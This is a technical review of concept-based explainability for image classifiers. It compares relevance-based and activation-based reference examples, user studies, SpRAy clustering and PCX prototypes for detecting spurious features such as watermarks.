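In most layers, there is no independent way to tell which set of examples is more accurate. The first layer is an exception, because its weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. In the bird classifier, channels 38 and 55 of the first layer both activate most strongly for green. ActMax gives green images for both, which correctly shows their strongest response but not how they differ. RelMax gives yellow images for channel 55, and the weights explain why. Both channels favour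 green, but channel 38 also suppresses red, while channel 55 suppresses blue. Yellow consists of red and green with little blue, so it activates channel 55 strongly and channel 38 much less.

### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues first gave a photograph of a safe to the ImageNet-trained version of VGG-16 used in the button example. An ordinary heatmap for the class "safe" highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark.

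To find the filters involved, the researchers added up the relevance within that band for each filter in the tenth of the network's 13 convolutional layers. Filters 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 had the highest totals. The researchers then compared the two kinds of reference examples for these filters.

The ActMax examples suggested that the six filters respond to white strokes. Those for filter 361 included spiders' webs and animals' whiskers, and none of the top images for the six filters pointed to watermarks. The RelMax examples for filter 361 mostly showed written characters. Both descriptions fit the filter, since white letters are made of white strokes. Webs and whiskers probably activate it more strongly than faint lettering does, but the lettering contributed more to the network's predictions.

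The researchers had already seen the watermark when they interpreted these examples. But someone with only the ActMax images would have had little reason to suspect a spurious feature, because a filter for thin white lines sounds like an ordinary part of an image classifier.

To see how much the prediction depended on the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant filters in the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in the four classes it had considered most likely. Confidence in "safe" declined, but the filters were not decisive for the correct classification. The researchers concluded that the network also relied on legitimate features of the safe and would work properly on pictures without a watermark. One photograph is limited evidence for that conclusion. This safe was recognisable without those filters, but another with fewer visible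 features might not be.

They then reversed the search and looked for the classes for which filter 361 was most relevant, which included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Pictures in all these classes had similar watermarks, in a thin white font that is easy to overlook. CRP heatmaps showed that the filter's relevance was on the lettering. The network had learned one spurious feature and used it for several classes, and the people who checked the dataset had apparently missed it.

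The watermark filter is the most convincing result for RelMax because anyone can confirm it by looking at the pictures. The researchers used relevance scores to decide where to look, but the watermarks are there whether or not the scores are accurate. It is less certain how much each class depends on the watermarks, since the removal test covered only the safe class.

The same search also found classes that use filter 361 legitimately. For "puma", the filter's relevance was on the animal's whiskers, and for "spider web" it was on the web itself. Deleting the filter would therefore remove useful evidence for some classes along with the shortcut for others. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the affected classes individually instead of pruning the filter from the network.

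### Is RelMax better?

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure which method explains a concept better, because the examples have to convey a meaning to a person. They instead measured robustness, by checking how much a set of examples changed when they switched from the sum target to the max target.

Switching between the sum and max targets generally changed RelMax sets less than ActMax sets. For channel 323 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, both RelMax targets and the ActMax sum gave images with a maritime theme, but the ActMax max gave mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. Channel 126, one layer lower, showed bow ties and neckties in three of the four sets, while the ActMax sum gave round shapes and orange objects. This is probably because water covers a large area, which suits the sum, while a bow tie is small, which suits the max. With ActMax, a user has to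 choose the right target before knowing what the channel responds to.

This is a practical advantage, but a stable method can still be inaccurate. One that returned the same eight pictures for every channel would be perfectly stable but useless. The researchers also point out that the classes for which channel 323 is most relevant include coral reefs and scuba divers, which matches the RelMax images. But the class ranking and the choice of images both depend on the same relevance scores, so an error in the scores could affect both.

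Such errors are possible because RelMax depends on an attribution method. Filter 361 has only three convolutional layers above it, so the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described has fewer layers in which to build up than in the bird classifier, but a different rule could still rank the images differently. Researchers have not settled on a rule. Achtibat and colleagues write that the best results may require careful tuning for each type of network, and Gibaru and Nyiri were still comparing five rules on VGG-16 in November 2026. One of their tests keeps only the pixels with the largest scores and checks whether the network still recognises the picture.

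The size of the output score can also affect the ranking. LRP distributes the score as relevance, so if it starts from the raw value, images with higher scores get more total relevance and RelMax will tend to favour them. The normalised measure that Xiong and colleagues propose would remove this effect, because the total is 1 for every image.

RelMax also ranks by the largest positive relevance, so a user would see that the keyboard filter supports laptops, but not that it counted against "remote control", unless they also looked at the bottom of the ranking.

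Both methods can find only what is in the dataset. For the Northern Flicker, Achtibat and colleagues first searched the bird photographs used to develop the classifier. The top images often showed whole birds of the same species, which shared several features, so it was hard to tell which feature mattered. After they added ImageNet pictures to the search, the examples for channel 130 shared little except dots, and those for channel 10 shared little except a red spot.

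Adding outside images causes a problem specific to RelMax. A bird classifier has no correct answer for a picture of a household object, so relevance for that picture measures how much a channel contributed to classifying the object as a bird. Such examples may still make the concept clearer, but they don't show how the channel helps the network classify images correctly.

Even on suitable data, RelMax shows only what the network has used a unit for, not everything the unit could do. In the small network above, x1 had no relevance on image P because x2 was larger. On a new image with x1 = 5 and x2 = 0, x1's relevance would be 5. Someone who had seen only RelMax examples from the old data might not expect whatever P shows to affect the output. Similarly, artichokes may contribute little through channel 350 on ImageNet but could contribute more on other pictures. The strongest activations, even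 unusual ones, are therefore worth knowing about when checking how a network might fail in new conditions.

Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets because they offer different perspectives on a unit. They also warn that activation-based examples may be adversarial, meaning that an image can activate a unit strongly without being typical of what the unit does.

### What later work chose

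ActMax has remained the common choice, even in work that uses relevance elsewhere. Dreyer, a lead author of the RelMax paper, and colleagues describe units by their most activating images and use relevance to filter out units that contribute little to the class under study. Similarly, *VITAL* (2025), a method for synthesising images, picks real reference patches by activation, then adjusts the synthetic image until its internal features, weighted by relevance, match those of the patches.

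Dreyer and colleagues also tested how many images to use when a computer assigns the labels, and found that the best number depends on the network. Labelling improved steeply up to about 15 images for a ResNet and then levelled off, but for two VGG models it was best with 5 and gradually got worse with more.

The principle is the same for language models, except that the examples are text instead of pictures. One of the two activation-based baselines in *Circuit Insights* (2025), MaxAct*, stores the 1,000 strongest activations of a feature and draws 15 examples from them at random. This gives more variety than taking the top 15 and doesn't require relevance scores. A fair test of RelMax would include a variant like this, because some of ActMax's faults may come from using only the top-ranked examples.

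Direct comparisons are rare. *CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, includes one that measures how mixed the examples for each channel are. For each channel, the researchers had GPT-4o, a model that can describe pictures, name three features in each of 15 image crops. A smaller language model merged descriptions with the same meaning. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the remaining features, which measures how evenly the descriptions are spread over different features, and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. A high score means that no feature dominates. People who judged which of two sets was more mixed agreed with the score in 75% of 300 pairs.

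Yu and colleagues calculated this score for relevance-based and activation-based examples in networks of different depths. In deeper networks, the activation-based sets were less mixed and the relevance-based sets were more mixed. Examples chosen by a third method, based on mutual information (a measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another), had lower scores.

This does not settle which method is better. A mixed set is harder to summarise, but it may accurately show that a unit responds to several things. An activation-based set might look more uniform only because it shows the things that activate the unit most strongly. Yu and colleagues used the relevance-based method, but they relied on Achtibat and colleagues' results for its accuracy and did not test it themselves.

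Achtibat and colleagues' user study does not fill the gap either. It compared the combination of CRP and RelMax with ordinary heatmaps, and no group of participants saw the same explanations with ActMax examples.

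## Testing whether people understand the explanations

Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study in September 2022. They trained a network to rely on a black border around the picture, then asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had affected the network's predictions.

### The black border

Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16. For the first, they added a thick black border to the training pictures of 30 randomly chosen classes, which made the border a useful clue. For the second, they put the border around every training picture, so it carried no information about the class.

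The test pictures all had borders. For the first network, the researchers used only pictures where cropping out the border lowered the class score by at least 20%, and the average drop was 31%. For the second network, cropping out the border changed the score by less than 2%. Each question therefore had a correct answer that did not depend on any explanation method.

The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five methods. Each person saw explanations for 14 pictures, seven from each network, and answered yes or no when asked whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation on ten-point scales.

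Four of the groups saw a single heatmap for each picture:

- **Integrated Gradients** gradually turns a neutral image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way.
- **SHAP** adds the patches of a picture in many different orders and averages how much the score changes when each patch appears.
- **Grad-CAM** weights the channels of a late convolutional layer by how strongly the class score depends on them, then adds them up into a coarse heatmap.
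- **LRP** gives the ordinary relevance heatmap, without separating the channels as CRP does.

The fifth group saw the four most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer. Each channel came with its CRP heatmap, a masked copy of the picture, masked RelMax examples and a short text label.

| Method | True positives (%) | True negatives (%) | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
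| CRP with RelMax | 89.1 | 72.6 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| SHAP | about 69 | about 48 | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| LRP | about 70 | about 44 | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |

True positives are pictures where the border mattered and participants said it did. True negatives are pictures where it didn't matter and participants said it didn't. The approximate rates for LRP and SHAP are calculated from their published accuracy and F1 score, which combines correct detections, false alarms and misses.

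Guessing would give 50% in the first three columns. Someone who always answered "yes" would have a true positive rate of 100% but a true negative rate of 0%, so judging a method requires both rates. With LRP heatmaps, participants reported an effect for about 70% of the pictures where there was one, but also for about 56% of those where there was none. With CRP, the figures were 89% and 27%. The CRP group's accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other group.

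Achtibat and colleagues describe why the heatmaps were hard to read. LRP and Grad-CAM heatmaps shifted towards the border when the border mattered, but occasionally they also showed high relevance there for the unaffected network. SHAP divided the border among many patches, and changing any one of them might hardly affect the score. Integrated Gradients produced noisy heatmaps. These results are poor because the test should have suited heatmaps, as the border is separate from the object in the picture.

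### Confidence and clarity

The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, although its accuracy was close to chance. The CRP group was the most accurate but gave its explanations the lowest clarity rating.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The Integrated Gradients group was 0.9 points more confident than the CRP group, but each average has a standard error of more than 1.5 points. CRP's clarity rating was only 0.8 points below Grad-CAM's.

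Other comparisons show a clearer mismatch between participants' ratings and their accuracy. The Integrated Gradients group was 6.5 points more confident than the Grad-CAM group but 12 points less accurate. The LRP group rated its heatmaps almost 8 points clearer than the CRP group rated its explanations, but its accuracy was 24 points lower. Because each person saw only one method, nobody could compare a simple heatmap with a more informative explanation.

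Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed some people in the CRP group. Four channels, each with several pictures, take longer to study than one heatmap. An explanation can be tiring to read and still lead to better answers, so asking people how clear they find it is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

### Limits of the design

The participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study measures how well people can confirm a suspicion. Someone checking a real network may not have one. In the safe example, the researchers first had to notice the watermark.

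The test also used only pictures in which the border mattered either a lot or hardly at all. Accuracy would probably be lower with intermediate cases included.

Mechanical Turk workers are generally not experts in machine learning, and Achtibat and colleagues note that some may spend hours on unrelated studies, which can hurt their performance. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well engineers would do with the same explanations.

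It is also unclear whether the advantage of the CRP explanation came from the separate heatmaps, the RelMax examples or the labels. The labels are a particular problem because the other groups had no text, and a label that mentioned a border or frame would have been a strong hint. MILAN, a model that describes sets of images in words, drafted the labels, and the researchers refined them where necessary. A new study could separate these effects by giving one group CRP without labels and another CRP with ActMax examples.

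*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) is a more recent comparison of concept-based methods. It uses a segmentation model to cut pictures into candidate concepts and reports more precise and reliable explanations than existing methods, based on experiments that included human studies. It does not settle the choice between RelMax and ActMax either.

### Testing reference examples on their own

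Other experiments have tested whether people can learn what a unit responds to from examples alone. These experiments used examples chosen or synthesised for high activation, so their results apply more directly to ActMax than to RelMax.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs with synthetic images as explanations of channels in InceptionV1. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. They then had to choose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

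Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Confidence and accuracy therefore increased together here, unlike in the border study.

The first experiment had only ten participants, but the results of a second, with 23, also favoured photographs. The second experiment found no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew about convolutional networks, so the border study's use of non-experts is less worrying, at least for the part of the task that involves reading examples.

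One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) suggests another reason for the result. For units in InceptionV1's last layer, the network processes synthetic images and photographs along very different paths through most of its layers.

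The two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the choice as easy as possible. A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), used a harder task, judging how changes to an image affect a unit. Participants scored 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no references. Photographs and other references helped about as much as synthetic images.

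The difference between the two tasks matters for concept-level explanations. Someone can match a new picture to a set of examples without knowing which part of the picture activates the unit. If all the examples show a dog on grass, another picture of a dog on grass is easy to choose, but it is harder to predict how the unit will respond if the grass is removed.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

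Another weakness of the choice between two photographs is that participants can score above chance even when the references give little information about the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with a control experiment, in which they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking. Guessing would give an average score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

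Participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the photographs. If those references and one photograph both show corn, the other photograph is the better choice, even for someone who has no idea what the unit responds to. An earlier study scored the ResNet at 83% and the transformer at 80%, but the transformer scored higher when Colin and colleagues measured each score from its own baseline.

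Participants still did better with photographs than with synthetic images when Borowski and colleagues left out the weakly activating references. With a single strongly activating image, they scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated a unit, and heatmaps for those photographs. One task was to click where the unit would respond in a new picture, and the other to describe the unit in words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. The units were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few learned directions.

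On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the best model was a transformer trained on labelled images, which scored 86. The lowest score was 71, for DINOv2, a newer model trained without labels. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's units, even though their descriptions of the same unit agreed least. This is further evidence that people can feel they understand a unit when they don't.

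Models whose units responded to small, confined areas were easier to understand. With only six models, this correlation cannot show that confined responses cause better understanding, but it fits the researchers' experience with masked examples, where hiding the surroundings changed how they interpreted a filter.

Human studies can cover only a limited number of units. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can process images, to choose which of two images activates a unit more. The test covers 1,000 units and 5,000 image pairs for each combination of dataset and image encoder. The reference images include strongly and weakly activating images, as well as reconstructions with the unit's effect amplified or suppressed. A RelMax condition would be easy to add to a test on this scale. People would still have to confirm the result, because a language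 model may respond to different cues than people do.

### Putting CRP into words

If people find CRP explanations overwhelming, a written summary might help. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, built a system that produces one with GPT-4o in four steps:

1. CRP selects the five most relevant channels in a layer of VGG-16 and provides a heatmap and representative images for each.
2. GPT-4o names the visual pattern that a channel's images have in common.
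3. GPT-4o compares this name with the highlighted part of the original picture and explains how the pattern relates to the prediction.
4. GPT-4o combines the five explanations into a short, non-technical summary without seeing the pictures again.

For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as an American chameleon, the summary lists "lizards", elongated shapes, green leaves or stems, a scaly texture, and "circular holes or openings". The last name came from images of cassette reels and birdhouses. That channel's heatmap highlighted the lizard's eye in the photograph, so GPT-4o explained that the eye was also round with a defined edge.

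The summary gives the five concepts shares of 40.62%, 21.35%, 21.29%, 8.60% and 8.14%. These add up to 100%, so they are evidently shares of the relevance of the five selected channels, not of the whole decision. VGG-16 usually spreads a decision over dozens of channels, so "lizards" probably accounted for much less than 40.62% of the prediction, though a reader could easily take that figure as its share of the whole.

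The third step can also make a doubtful interpretation sound reasonable. GPT-4o had named one channel after parallel wooden sticks. In a picture of a cheeseburger, that channel's relevance fell on the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers. That may be right, but the system did not test it, for example by removing the fries and checking whether the score changed.

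If the named concept is missing from the highlighted region, the prompt instructs GPT-4o to first consider whether the concept and the region often occur together, as sand and camels do. If it finds no connection, it should treat the concept as irrelevant to the prediction. But CRP selected the channel because it was relevant, so a mismatch is more likely to mean that the name is wrong or that the network relies on something unexpected, which a user would want to know.

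Kůr and colleagues evaluated the system with 21 volunteers, who rated explanations for eight ImageNet pictures. These are the main results:

| Statement | Agree (%) | Not sure (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the representative images | 78 | 10 | 11 |
| The description identifies the highlighted areas | 61 | 13 | 26 |
| The explanation of the concept is useful | 65 | 15 | 21 |
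| The summary adds no new information | 83 | 10 | 7 |
| The summary is helpful | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| The summary is more helpful than the separate descriptions | 33 | 35 | 33 |

Participants found the explanation for the most relevant concept useful in 92% of cases, compared with 56% to 58% for the other four. Agreement on the highlighted areas was 85% for the most relevant concept and 52% to 58% for the rest. Showing all five concepts may therefore confuse people as well as inform them.

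The first two statements are a useful check on the names, because participants could compare the text with the pictures. The usefulness ratings are weaker evidence, because participants did not have to predict anything about the network and no comparison group saw CRP without the text. In the border study, LRP heatmaps received the highest clarity rating but led to answers only slightly better than guessing. Fluent text could also earn high ratings without helping people answer much better, so the obvious next test is to repeat the border task with and without the written summary.

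## Why comparing pixels fails and what replaced it

The methods described so far explain one decision or one unit at a time. But a model may recognise the same class in several ways, and finding them means comparing the explanations of hundreds or thousands of decisions and grouping those that are alike, which requires a measure of similarity. Comparing images or heatmaps pixel by pixel, the obvious choice, fails even on very simple patterns.

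### Stripes, shifted stripes and grey

In a row of four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, stripes have the values 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The squared distance between two rows is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

| Compared with 0, 1, 0, 1 | Squared differences | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted stripes: 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
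| Plain grey: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 1 |

Plain grey comes out as the closer match even though it has no stripes. The shifted stripes are as far from the original as any row of four pixels can be. Cosine similarity gives the same ranking, with 0 for the shifted stripes and about 0.71 for grey. Both measures compare each position only with the same position in the other row, so moving a pattern counts as changing it.

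A single channel can fix this. Suppose its filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and replaces negative results with zero. The activations are 1, 0, 1 for the original stripes, 0, 1, 0 for the shifted ones and 0, 0, 0 for grey. If we keep only the highest activation in each row, we get 1, 1 and 0. The two striped rows now match and the grey row differs, but we no longer know where the stripes are.

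### Grouping heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to find a model's strategies by grouping its heatmaps. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), is the program that exposed the aeroplane classifier's reliance on padding. It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a small grid of the same size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours.
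4. Use the links to divide the heatmaps into groups, and show these to a person.

The fourth step uses spectral clustering, which estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. L has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. For example, if four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the estimate is the number of eigenvalues close to zero before a jump.

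For the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, SpRAy found four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- the tag in portrait pictures
- hurdles and other equipment for horse riding
- the tag in landscape pictures

When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves, they found only one dense group, arranged by the colours and layout of the scenes. The tag covers very few pixels, so it hardly affects the distance between two photographs, but it stands out in the heatmaps because the classifier gave it so much relevance.

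But SpRAy counted the tag as two strategies, probably because the tag's relevance falls in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. For example, in a row of four pixels, the heatmap is 1, 0, 0, 0 if all the relevance is on a tag at the left end, and 0, 0, 0, 1 if the tag is at the right end. The squared distance between these heatmaps is 2, while the squared distance from either one to a heatmap with 0.25 everywhere is only 0.75, so the same feature in another place is again a worse match than no clear feature at all.

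Splitting one tag into two groups did little harm, because anyone looking at the groups could see what they had in common. A feature that appears in a different place in every picture is a bigger problem, because it may not form a group at all.

Reading the eigenvalues by hand is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) automated more of the method. It scored each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separated into groups, so that people could inspect the most suspicious classes first. SpRAy is still used on brain scans, for example in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025). Medical scans can be aligned so that each position shows roughly the same anatomy, which makes comparing heatmaps by position more reasonable.

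### From positions to units

SpRAy can also group decisions by the relevance of each channel instead of by heatmaps, with one number for each channel and no positions.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared the two versions of SpRAy on a ResNet50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Grouping the heatmaps revealed pictures with a black circle around the edge, in much the same place each time. Grouping by channel relevance found the circle too, as well as a group of pictures that contained rulers. Those ruler pictures were scattered throughout the heatmap results. Both versions used the same network and pictures, so the heatmap version missed the rulers because of how it described the network's decisions.

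Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out another advantage of comparing channel relevances instead of pixels. A background texture and a colour cast can cover the same pixels, so their heatmaps may look alike. But separate channels deeper in the network may respond to them, and then the relevances of those channels differ. However, they also found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with groups of very few pictures.

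### Typical decisions as prototypes

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced, also describes each decision by the relevance of the units. It then builds a statistical model of the decisions for each class:

1. For every training picture of the class, calculate the relevance of each unit in one layer, added up over all positions.
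2. Divide these values by the sum of their absolute sizes. In the toy network with feathers, the relevances 6, 2 and −2 become 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the resulting vectors. This describes them as several overlapping clouds, each with a centre and a spread.
4. Treat each centre as a prototype, and illustrate it with the training picture whose vector is closest.

A prototype is a typical way of reaching a decision. In an example from Fraunhofer HHI's *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, a prototype for a classifier of cats and dogs might correspond to one breed of dog. The vectors are also the same length for every picture, which *Reveal to Revise* (2023) describes as an advantage for large datasets.

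To judge how unusual a new decision is, PCX calculates its log-likelihood under the model for the class:

L(ν) = log Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, C_i)

Here ν is the vector of relevances for the new decision. Cloud i has the centre μ_i, and its weight λ_i is roughly the share of training decisions that belong to it. The covariance matrix C_i describes its spread, including which units tend to vary together. N is the Gaussian density, whose logarithm is:

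log N(ν; μ, C) = constant − ½ (ν − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ν − μ)

The constant depends on the cloud but not on the new decision. The lower L is, the more unusual the decision.

Suppose there is only one unit and one cloud, and fur's share of the relevance in dog pictures averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new picture where the share is 0.60 is three standard deviations below the average. The last term is then ½ × 3² = 4.5, so the density is about 90 times (e^4.5) lower than at the centre.

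With several units, the combination of their values matters as well. Suppose two units, "water" and "reflections", usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are one standard deviation above average, the product (ν − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ν − μ) is about 1.1. If one is above and the other below by the same amount, it is 10. The Euclidean distance from the average would be the same for both decisions, even though the second is much more unusual.

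PCX also shows what makes a decision unusual by subtracting the prototype from the new vector. For one photograph of a flamingo, Dreyer and colleagues found more relevance than usual on a "water" unit and less on a "red color" unit. An ordinary explanation lists what the model used but can't show that something normally important was missing.

The user has to choose the number of prototypes. A single prototype for ImageNet's "fireboat" class shows boats spraying water, while adding more separates out the boats that aren't spraying. But using more prototypes makes them less stable when the data change. Dreyer and colleagues warn that covariance estimates become unreliable with few pictures. A full covariance matrix for a layer with 512 channels, for example, has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate.

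### Does relevance describe decisions better than activation?

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX with relevances and with activations on three networks trained on ImageNet. In the first test, they built one prototype for each of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and assigned new pictures to the most likely prototype, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the second, they measured how well the likelihood separated pictures of those eight classes from pictures of five other classes in the same family. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The results are averaged over several layers and listed in the order VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0.

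| Description of a decision | Correct prototype (%) | Detecting other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, basic LRP rule | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 |
| Relevance, mostly z+ rule | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 65.6 / 73.3 / 68.2 |
| Highest activation | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 |
| Average activation | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

Relevance did much better than activation on both tests, but the comparison is biased in its favour. LRP starts from the output for a particular class, so the relevances already contain information about that class, while activations do not. Another test avoids this problem by switching off the units that matter most to the nearest prototype and measuring how far the class score falls. Relevance also did better on this test, but by a much smaller margin (12.2 against 11.9 for the highest activation on VGG-16, and 14.2 against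 12.5 on ResNet-18).

Sixt and colleagues had shown that the z+ rule gradually erases the difference between classes on the way down through the network, so it is expected to score lower than the other LRP rule, as the second row shows. The rule that produces the clearest heatmaps is therefore not necessarily the best one for comparing decisions.

The covariance matrices also helped. Replacing the mixture model with k-means, a simpler method that finds only the centres, lowered the second score from 82.8 to 77.6 on EfficientNet-B0 and by about two points on the other networks.

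Dreyer and colleagues also gave bird classifiers unrelated pictures, such as rooms and textures. PCX separated these from bird photographs with an average score of 98.0. A method that uses only the model's confidence scored 92.0, and one that measures how far the activations are from their usual pattern scored 80.8. For models trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, a method called Energy did slightly better than PCX on average, but PCX also shows which units made a picture look unusual.

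### Typical is not the same as right

Many searches for spurious features look for outliers, assuming that a model behaves differently when it relies on a spurious feature. PCX found such a case in ImageNet's "carton" class, where a cluster of pictures showed cats sitting in boxes and VGG-16 used the cats as evidence for "carton".

The most relevant unit for the carton class's main prototype responded to a faint grey watermark in Chinese that covered the whole picture. So many carton pictures had the watermark that the model normally relied on it. A search for outliers would therefore have missed it, and PCX would have rated a new decision based on it as ordinary.

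Blurred pictures caused a similar problem. VGG-16 classified a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset as a "Windsor tie", and PCX didn't flag it, because many training pictures of ties were blurred too. Comparing the picture with the prototype at least explained the failure, since a "blur" unit was highly relevant to both.

Prototypes can also reveal faults in the data. Dreyer and colleagues found tigers labelled "tiger cat" and leopard lacewing butterflies labelled "lacewing", a different insect. A person still has to judge whether each prototype is acceptable, but there are far fewer prototypes than pictures.

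### Cars and floods seen from a drone

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said et al., March 2026) applies CRP and PCX to two networks that analyse drone photographs of flooding in the Ahr valley in Germany. PIDNet-small marks which pixels show floodwater, and YOLOv6s6 draws boxes around cars.

| | PIDNet-small | YOLOv6s6 |
|---|---|---|
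| Parameters | 8.06 million | 41.32 million |
| Training pictures | 1,321 | 435 |
| Validation pictures | 244 | 179 |
| Performance | 91% of pixels correct | F1 score of 0.571 for cars |

PIDNet needed a new LRP rule because in some places it multiplies a signal by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, since the gate's effect is already part of the result. This keeps the total relevance the same, but the explanation can't show what determined the gate's value.

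The four prototypes they fitted for YOLOv6s6 were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurred cars. The training labels said only "car", so the network had developed these distinctions by itself. However, the division by colour may partly reflect the choice of layer, because the relevances came from the network's first block, and early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges and colours.

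The blurred group made up 11% of the training examples. Its prototype had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average for all cars, so units that normally counted towards a car counted against one here. Heydari and colleagues take this as a sign of poor data and suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this group. LRP could also be the cause, because most relevances can change sign if the network is unsure and the raw score is negative.

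The ten flood prototypes separated long, narrow stretches of water from flooded plains and small floods in streets. Two others were less similar to the average and probably represent unusual floods.

The most practical result was that PCX flagged a false detection. YOLOv6s6 had detected a white car where there was only a window in a roof. PCX marked the detection as an outlier because the unit for "white vehicle side windows" had far more relevance than in the nearest prototype. This is a plausible way to catch errors, but the evidence is a single example. Anyone planning to use it in an emergency would need to know how many false detections it catches and how many real cars it flags.

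Heydari and colleagues also switched channels off and on in order of importance. Ranking channels by activation worked only slightly better than ordering them randomly, while LRP and two gradient-based methods did clearly better. This result supports using relevance and, unlike the animal test, doesn't rely on class labels.

### Three spaces

When applied to heatmaps, SpRAy compares decisions in pixel space, while PCX compares them in the space of the model's own units. SemanticLens uses the embedding space of a second model, such as CLIP. Papers often call all three spaces "embeddings", along with the two-dimensional maps from programs such as t-SNE and UMAP. Those maps only display distances from another space, and they distort those distances.

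| Space | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Exact appearance and position | The similarity between a feature and the same feature elsewhere |
| The model's own units | What the model detects and, with relevance, what it uses | Names, and usually position |
| A second model's embeddings | Similarity in content, and a link to words | Anything the second model doesn't represent, and the link to the decision |

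The numbers in a model's own space have no labels, and working out what they represent can be difficult. In the carton example, unit 328 appeared to respond to spiders' webs, and Dreyer and colleagues thought writing on the boxes or the watermark probably activated it too. The numbering is also arbitrary, so unit 328 in one network has nothing to do with unit 328 in another, and two models can't be compared unit by unit.

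An embedding space such as CLIP's solves both problems because it can represent pictures from any model's units as well as words. Pahde and colleagues call automatic naming with models like CLIP a promising way to search for expected and unexpected concepts.

But the second model may not measure similarity the way the first does. CLIP would probably place whole pictures of a horse and a Ferrari far apart, although the horse classifier relied on the same copyright tag in both. Conversely, if CLIP gives almost the same embedding to a picture with a faint watermark and one without, searching its embedding space won't separate them, even if the watermark changes the first model's decision.

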